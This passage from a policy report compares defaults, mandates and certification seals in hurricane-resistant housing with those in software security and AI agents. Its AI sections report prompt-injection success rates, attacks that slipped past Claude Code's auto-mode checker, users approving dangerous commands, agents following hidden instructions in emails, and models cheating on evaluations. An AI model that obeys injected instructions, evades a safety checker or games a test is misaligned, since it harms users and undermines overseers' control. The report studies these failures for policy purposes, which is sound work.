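Alabama's insurance discounts came before almost all the seals, so there is no earlier period that would show how many people wanted the seal alone. The insurance data give an idea of what the discounts were worth: owners of Gold homes paid an average of $962 a year less in premiums than their neighbours in conventional homes. Estimates of the extra cost of building a new home to the Gold standard range from 0.5 to 3 per cent, or about $1,500 to $9,200 for a typical home in the study. The lower premium would therefore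 cover the extra cost within ten years, even for an owner who took no pride in the certificate and had no wish to copy the neighbours.

The financial case for a FORTIFIED Roof is weaker for an owner who replaces an existing roof. Owners of homes with these roofs paid $333 a year less in premiums than their neighbours, so a $13,000 roof would take 39 years to pay for itself through premium savings. With a $10,000 grant, the owner would recover the remaining $3,000 in nine years. An owner who needs a new roof anyway has less to recover, and these calculations leave out the damage the roof prevents. Even so, the large bill and small discount suggest that inertia alone doesn't explain why many owners did nothing before the grants.

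Buyers also pay an average of 7 per cent more for a FORTIFIED home than for an identical home without the designation, according to Awondo and colleagues, cited in the Hurricane Sally study. The higher price could reflect both the insurance discount and the value buyers place on safety they can't see for themselves. If buyers of Gold homes expected to save $962 a year on insurance indefinitely and discounted the savings at 5 per cent, they would value those savings at about $19,000, or 6 per cent of the price of a $306,000 house. The insurance discount alone could therefore explain most of the higher price of Gold homes. The same calculation gives only about 2.5 per cent for FORTIFIED Roof homes, so the seal and the stronger roof could explain more of their higher price.

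After Sally, the number of new seals that homeowners and builders earned each year rose from 5,770 in 2020 to 9,522 in 2021. It fell to 7,429 in 2022, much as flood insurance declines after a flood, but rose again to 9,508 in 2023. Some of the increase in 2021 probably came from repairs under the rebuilding option, so the figures don't show whether the storm changed anyone's mind.

Nobody has shown that a seal on one house leads the neighbours to want one, the effect Meyer and Kunreuther expected when they suggested seals as a remedy for herding. Researchers could test this by comparing streets where a grant lottery happened to produce several sealed homes with streets where it produced none. Meyer and Kunreuther suggest building codes as a fallback if seals don't create a social norm.

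### The evidence on each intervention

The confidence ratings below are judgements about how well each study separates the intervention from other causes.

| Intervention | Design | Effect on take-up | Effect on losses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default right to sue in car insurance | Comparison of two states with opposite defaults | Higher where the right was the default | Not applicable | Moderate, since the states may differ in other ways |
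| Default flood cover, Netherlands | Random assignment in a survey | Up 17 to 18 percentage points | Not measured, and insurance doesn't prevent damage | High for survey answers, low for real purchases |
| Default flood cover, UK | Random assignment in a survey | No overall change, and a fall among people who had been flooded | Not measured | Moderate overall, low for the fall |
| Longer time horizon | Six experiments with real payments | More protection, with no sign of fading over repeated decisions | Not measured | Moderate, and lower for very small risks |
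| Flood insurance as a mortgage condition | Comparison of the UK and the Netherlands, and American policy records | About 95% covered in the UK, but apparently weak compliance in the United States | Not measured | Low for the effect of the requirement alone |
| Florida's hurricane code | Claims by decade of building, and a small study of one storm | Compulsory for new homes | Conflicting results | Low |
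| California's wildfire codes | Homes of different ages on the same street, with and without a code | Compulsory for new homes, against about a third who would protect them voluntarily | 13 percentage points fewer homes destroyed | High for losses, low for the voluntary share |
| FORTIFIED seal with discounts, grants and local codes | Yearly counts, and sealed homes against their nearest neighbours | From 1,372 homes in 2015 to 52,805 in 2024 | 73 to 76% fewer claims, leaving out falling trees | High that sealed homes did better, low that the seal itself raised take-up |
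| Independent inspection | Sealed homes and code homes, each against their neighbours | Not measured | 73% fewer claims against 34% for roofs, but little difference at the Gold level | Low to moderate |

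## Defaults, mandates and seals in software security and AI

A software company can turn on a protective setting for millions of customers within weeks and then count how many of their accounts are hacked. Trials of defaults in software have therefore been much larger than the flood insurance surveys, and they involved real accounts. But most of the figures come from the companies that made the change, which seldom publish enough detail to rule out other causes.

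### Security settings that start switched on

Two-step verification requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a tap on the owner's phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. In *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*, Google said it planned to enrol 150 million more users automatically by the end of 2021 and to make the check compulsory for 2 million YouTube creators. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had done both and had seen 50 per cent fewer compromised accounts among those users.

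Kim, a director of account security at Google, does not say what the 50 per cent is measured against. The wording suggests a fall over time. If so, a general decline in attacks could explain part of it. SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two step verification cut compromises in half* took it to mean that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as others. In that case, the two groups may have differed from the start. The effect looks large on either reading, and Google achieved it without making the protection any cheaper.

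Inertia probably explains why many of these users had left the setting off. But the second step takes time, and some may have decided their accounts weren't worth the trouble. Kim doesn't say how many people turned it off again, which would be useful to know.

Since October 2019, Microsoft has given new organisational customers a package of "security defaults" that includes a second sign-in check. It reports that it enabled the defaults for 20 million customers on free accounts and that 94 per cent have kept them, so few can have objected strongly. Microsoft explains that people setting up a company's email want the shortest path to a working system and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, adds that many companies have no IT staff and don't know the settings exist. Defaults help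 both companies that put security off and companies that don't know about the settings, so the 94 per cent figure doesn't show which problem was more common.

Weinert also reports that more than 30 million organisations with the defaults suffered 80 per cent fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers overall. The defaults may not explain the whole gap, because customers who signed up before October 2019 did not get them automatically and may have had older systems that were easier to attack. A better test would compare organisations that signed up just before the change with those that signed up just after it, much as Baylis and Boomhower compared houses built before and after a new building code.

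Weinert also reports that more than 99.9 per cent of hacked accounts had no second sign-in check, but how much protection this implies depends on how many of all accounts had one. If 10 per cent of all accounts used the check and only 0.1 per cent of hacked accounts did, users of the check were about 99 per cent less likely to be hacked. If only 1 per cent of all accounts used it, they were about 90 per cent less likely.

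In 2022 Microsoft began extending the defaults to older customers, starting with those who had never changed a security setting. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. This resembles the "smart defaults" that Robinson and colleagues proposed for flood insurance, because it targets customers who have probably never made a decision and leaves alone those who have.

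Automatic updates have had a smaller effect. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates repaired half the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. They also cite a study in which about 3 per cent of automated security updates to the outside code that programs rely on stopped the program from building, so a firm that tests each update first may have a sound reason for the delay.

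### What AI agents may do without asking

Among the 30 AI agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, the documented defaults for involving a person depended mainly on the type of product. Three command-line agents asked permission before editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only at risky steps, such as signing in or paying. On six platforms for business agents, an agent could start work when an email arrived or a record changed, and finish it without human involvement. Four agents that could act on their own had no documented way for the user to stop them.

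HubSpot's platform asks for approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Nobody is watching those runs, so an agent could obey an instruction hidden in the data that triggered it without anyone noticing.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works inside a remote virtual computer with limited network access, and it asks the user before completing a purchase. Perplexity's Comet has no documented isolation and does not ask. OpenAI sells its agent with both protections, so they don't seem to make a consumer product impossible. They may drive away some customers, but Staufer and colleagues did not measure sales.

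### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Asking for approval protects users only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but says that it keeps people from leaving the agent to do a large task unattended, and that some developers turned the checks off.

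Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the prompts. That figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 per cent. Other figures are more worrying:

- Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, but only 3 per cent of requests for individual actions.
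- A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.
- Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything.

Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The published totals imply the following results:

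| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with people getting used to approving harmless requests, although testers who got through more prompts may also have been less careful.

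The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk, so real users may do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change it wanted to make. Even so, the gap is so wide that a company relying on approval prompts alone should assume staff will approve many dangerous actions.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and it stopped charging those customers for the extra check. Unlike the defaults that Google and Microsoft introduced, this one prompts people less often. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to adopt it, because business customers who used auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive already, but a safeguard that saves time is much easier for a developer to adopt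 than one that makes the product worse.

Auto mode can also fail, and an attacker can study it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found attacks that got past the checker and shared some of them with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, it missed 7 per cent of all Apollo's attacks, down from 12 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and this may work better when they are rarely asked to review anything.

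Auto mode's value against prompt injection depends on the model it protects. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without permission checks, with an average attack success rate of 0.09 per cent. Automatic review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it was more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the model had full access and 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer checked its actions. The tests left out the browser safeguards that both companies build into their products.

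### Repair deadlines for American federal agencies

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *BOD 22-01*, which ordered civilian federal agencies to repair certain software flaws by set dates. According to the order, attackers have used fewer than 4 per cent of known flaws, so agencies should repair those first. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that CISA adds a flaw to its public list only if it has an official identifier, there is credible evidence that attackers are using it, and a repair or other effective mitigation exists. An agency that leaves a listed flaw open therefore can't say that nothing could be done.

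Goldstein and colleagues found that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent at the federal agencies and by 31 per cent at state and local governments and infrastructure operators. These governments and operators did not have to obey the order but had signed up for CISA's scanning service.

If the federal share would also have fallen by 31 per cent without the order, it would have ended at 69 per cent of its starting level. It actually ended at 28 per cent, so on that assumption the order reduced it by a further 59 per cent. This estimate could be too low, because organisations that volunteer for scanning are probably more careful than most, or too high, because the federal agencies may have started with more old flaws that were easy to clear. CISA was also assessing its own order.

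*A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the outside company Bitsight, reached a similar conclusion by scanning the internet-facing systems of 1.4 million organisations during 2023. It estimated that federal agencies repaired 53.6 per cent of critical flaws on time when the deadline was one week, compared with 34.2 per cent for other organisations. Across all deadlines, the average difference was about 15 percentage points.

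Government bodies in general were among the slowest to repair flaws, so being part of a government doesn't seem to explain the federal agencies' speed. Their size may have helped, because large organisations repaired flaws faster than small ones. The data also cover only flaws that Bitsight could detect from outside, which included 195 of those on CISA's list.

The list and its deadlines are public, so other organisations had the same information, but the agencies also had to act on it and report their progress. According to SecurityWeek, the order did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline. Evidently, a deadline and a report to a supervisor can change an organisation's behaviour without a fine, though many agencies still finished late.

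### When there are more flaws than staff can repair

*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that organisations in general fully repaired 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The typical time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days.

The number of flaws to repair also grew, so the lower percentage repaired does not necessarily mean growing neglect. The security company Qualys, which contributed data to Verizon's report, counted 527.3 million cases of a listed flaw on a machine, up from 295.8 million. If Verizon's percentages apply to these counts, security teams made about 22 per cent more repairs, up from about 112 million to 137 million, but still fell further behind. A team in this position must leave some known flaws open, so it matters whether it leaves the right ones.

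In June 2026, CISA replaced its 2021 order with one that allows for this limit. CISA (2026) says the new order requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer action on the rest. An agency considers whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to repair a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade.

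Sistany thinks CISA is right to set priorities but sees a weakness in its criteria, which give priority to flaws that outsiders are likely to find. A serious design error deep inside an internal system therefore goes to the bottom of the list. As AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers may reach those errors sooner than the criteria allow for.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new repair times. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date. The government can thus use contracts to impose a mandate on private companies without a new law.

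### How long vendors take to fix a reported flaw

A private deadline can also press companies to act. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws found by researchers to software vendors, gives them 120 days to fix each one. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 of its notices and found that, among flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

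Tools for writing and testing software improved greatly over that decade, so we might have expected fixes to speed up. One explanation for why they didn't is that vendors work to the deadline, in which case a shorter deadline might bring faster fixes. Another is that writing the fix takes little of the time, and most of it goes on testing, adapting the fix to older versions and scheduling a release. A histogram of repair times could help to distinguish these explanations, because fixes would bunch just before day 120 if vendors were working to the deadline.

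Much shorter times are possible for some products. Google's Chrome browser had a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, Chrome fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, or the reports may have been better.

A study cited in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) found that software vendors responded faster when an official body disclosed a flaw than when someone else did. Maintainers who receive too many reports may fix very few of them. Lbath and colleagues found that software owners had fixed 82 of 87 selected reports from Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws, but only 165 of 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers. The batches differed in age and severity, so volume may not fully explain the gap.

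### What the law requires of the companies that make software

The federal orders bind organisations that run software. Makers of software have weaker duties for now, because European laws mostly take effect when somebody suffers harm or an attacker strikes, whatever the company already knew. Sistany discusses the main ones:

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
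| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules from September 2026 | Attackers are using a flaw in its product | Warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, remaining rules from December 2027 | No incident needed | Release products without known exploitable flaws, and repair later ones without delay |
| NIS2, an EU law on essential services | A serious disruption | Report it |
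| NIS2, Article 21 | No incident needed | Maintain a process for handling flaws |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes harm | Answer a claim for compensation |

Until December 2027, none of these laws requires a company to fix a known flaw before it releases a product. A developer might find in testing that a hidden instruction makes its email assistant forward a user's mail. If the developer records the flaw and ships the product anyway, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require it to tell anyone until an attacker exploits the flaw. From December 2027, the Act will also require the developer to release its products without known exploitable flaws. This duty is tied to the developer's own risk assessment, so its effect will depend largely on how strictly the authorities check those assessments.

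Disclosure laws, like those some American states have adopted for the largest AI developers, could help buyers choose. But a developer can satisfy a duty to publish its test results by publishing bad ones. An audit can confirm that the results are genuine, and mandatory incident reports can warn other companies, but neither requires the developer to make an attack less likely.

A compliance specialist told Sistany that the reporting rules could achieve more than Sistany expected, because vendors dislike having to alert the authorities within 24 hours and so should fix known flaws before anyone attacks. Sistany accepts this but thinks the rules would mainly change which flaws vendors fix first. Vendors would concentrate on flaws that outsiders could easily find, and the total number fixed would still depend on how many engineers they had.

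Liability affects the decision more directly, though only after someone has been hurt. If a company recorded a flaw, rated it as serious and postponed the repair, its files are strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. That should encourage repairs, but it could also encourage the company to keep fewer records or run fewer tests, the incentive Rane criticised in AI developers.

A duty to fix known flaws could make this worse if a company can comply by not looking for them. CISA's 2026 order avoids this problem by having agencies' scan results sent automatically to a government dashboard. An agency's deadline can start when its own scan finds a flaw, but CISA would notice if the agency stopped scanning. Sistany argues that a similar rule for vendors would need an independent record of their findings, perhaps through an auditor or a contract with a customer. Sistany accepts that this argument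 would be wrong if lawmakers imposed the duty without such a record and companies still found as many flaws as before.

Buyers could act sooner by asking what share of the flaws a vendor had found were fixed at release. For example, a hypothetical vendor that found 200 flaws and fixed 150 would score 75 per cent. If it searched less thoroughly next time, found 100 and fixed 90, its score would rise to 90 per cent even though customers might be no safer. Sistany therefore wants vendors to publish how they searched for flaws along with the score.

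The measure suits ordinary software better than AI. Under Sistany's rules, a flaw counts as fixed only when it is no longer in the product, so mitigating it doesn't count. No developer can yet remove prompt injection from a language model, so a developer that had cut successful attacks by 95 per cent would get the same score on that flaw as one that had done nothing.

### What security and AI certificates cover

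A certificate can help a buyer who can't judge a product's safety, as the FORTIFIED seal does for houses, but it covers only what the inspector examined. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which evaluators test a product's security against attackers up to a stated level. Sistany points out that a certified product can contain known, unfixed flaws. Evaluators call these residual vulnerabilities and accept them if only an attacker above the stated level could exploit them.

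To make that judgement, evaluators estimate how much time and expertise an attack would take. AI can reduce both, so an attack that once needed months of a specialist's work might take an amateur a few days. The scheme reviews a certificate when the product changes or the certificate's term ends, not when attacks become easier, so the evaluators' judgement may no longer hold a year after they sign.

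Certificates are common among companies that sell AI agents. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents they examined, even though few developers publish the results of their safety tests. Most of the certificates concern how a company protects data and manages security in general. HubSpot, for example, holds several, but a customer can't learn from them how often one of its agents would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

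Standards for AI have begun to appear. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks such as poor transparency or weak accountability. An outside auditor who certifies a company against such a standard examines its management system, usually with a yearly check and a full reassessment every three years. A developer might release several models between visits. Gao and colleagues note that such frameworks are often too general to guide developers' daily work, and many of the developers they interviewed said they lacked that guidance.

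UL 3115 is closer to a building inspection because it concerns the product. Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that writes safety standards, published it in 2026 for AI in physical devices and in digital products such as customer service chatbots. It covers model robustness, privacy, bias and transparency, and assessors are meant to use it alongside existing standards for each type of product. How useful it is for an email assistant will depend on whether assessors test the finished assistant with attacks or only read about its safeguards, and on how soon they reassess it after the developer changes the model.

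Neither AI standard is supported by evidence like the insurance claims after Hurricane Sally. To get such evidence, researchers would need to compare security incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones, and account for the likelihood that careful companies are more willing to be inspected.

### Why a rule for AI is harder to write than a building code

A building code can specify a fire-resistant roof because the roof will be much the same in ten years and wildfires don't adapt to the code. CISA's list has a similar advantage, since an agency can check whether it has installed a particular repair. Prompt injection would fail CISA's third condition if CISA required a complete repair, and if CISA accepted partial mitigation, it would have to decide how much is enough.

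A law could set a maximum success rate for attacks, but developers have no agreed test for measuring it. On the benchmark in OpenAI's system card, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in an estimated 27 per cent of cases when they had fifteen attempts at each scenario. In tests by Trajectory Labs, single attempts succeeded 19 per cent of the time when the model had full access and about 6 per cent of the time with automatic review. A legal limit of 10 per cent would therefore allow or forbid the same model depending on the test and the settings.

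A rule about reward hacking would face similar disagreements about scoring. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended heavily on whether cheating counted as success. A regulator could require developers to count cheating as failure, but would first have to define it well enough for two assessors to agree.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer, which Anthropic acknowledged could change the results. An update can undo part of an earlier improvement. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo's attacks, the new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. An inspector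 would have to repeat the whole test after each update, including some attacks the developer had never seen.

A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by specifying how developers build a product instead of how it must perform. This approach has worked in ordinary software. Google developers adopted programming languages that prevent a common class of memory errors, and these errors fell from 76 per cent of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for these languages as strong.

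For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be a rule that a product sold only to summarise email must be unable to send it. An inspector could check this in minutes, and the rule would still work after the developer changed the model or attackers invented a new trick. But it would not help with an assistant that also answers mail. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for limiting privileges as weak, because practitioners recommend it widely but nobody has measured how much harm it prevents. A regulator who adopted the rule now would have a sound technical argument for it, but not the kind of loss records that support California's wildfire code.
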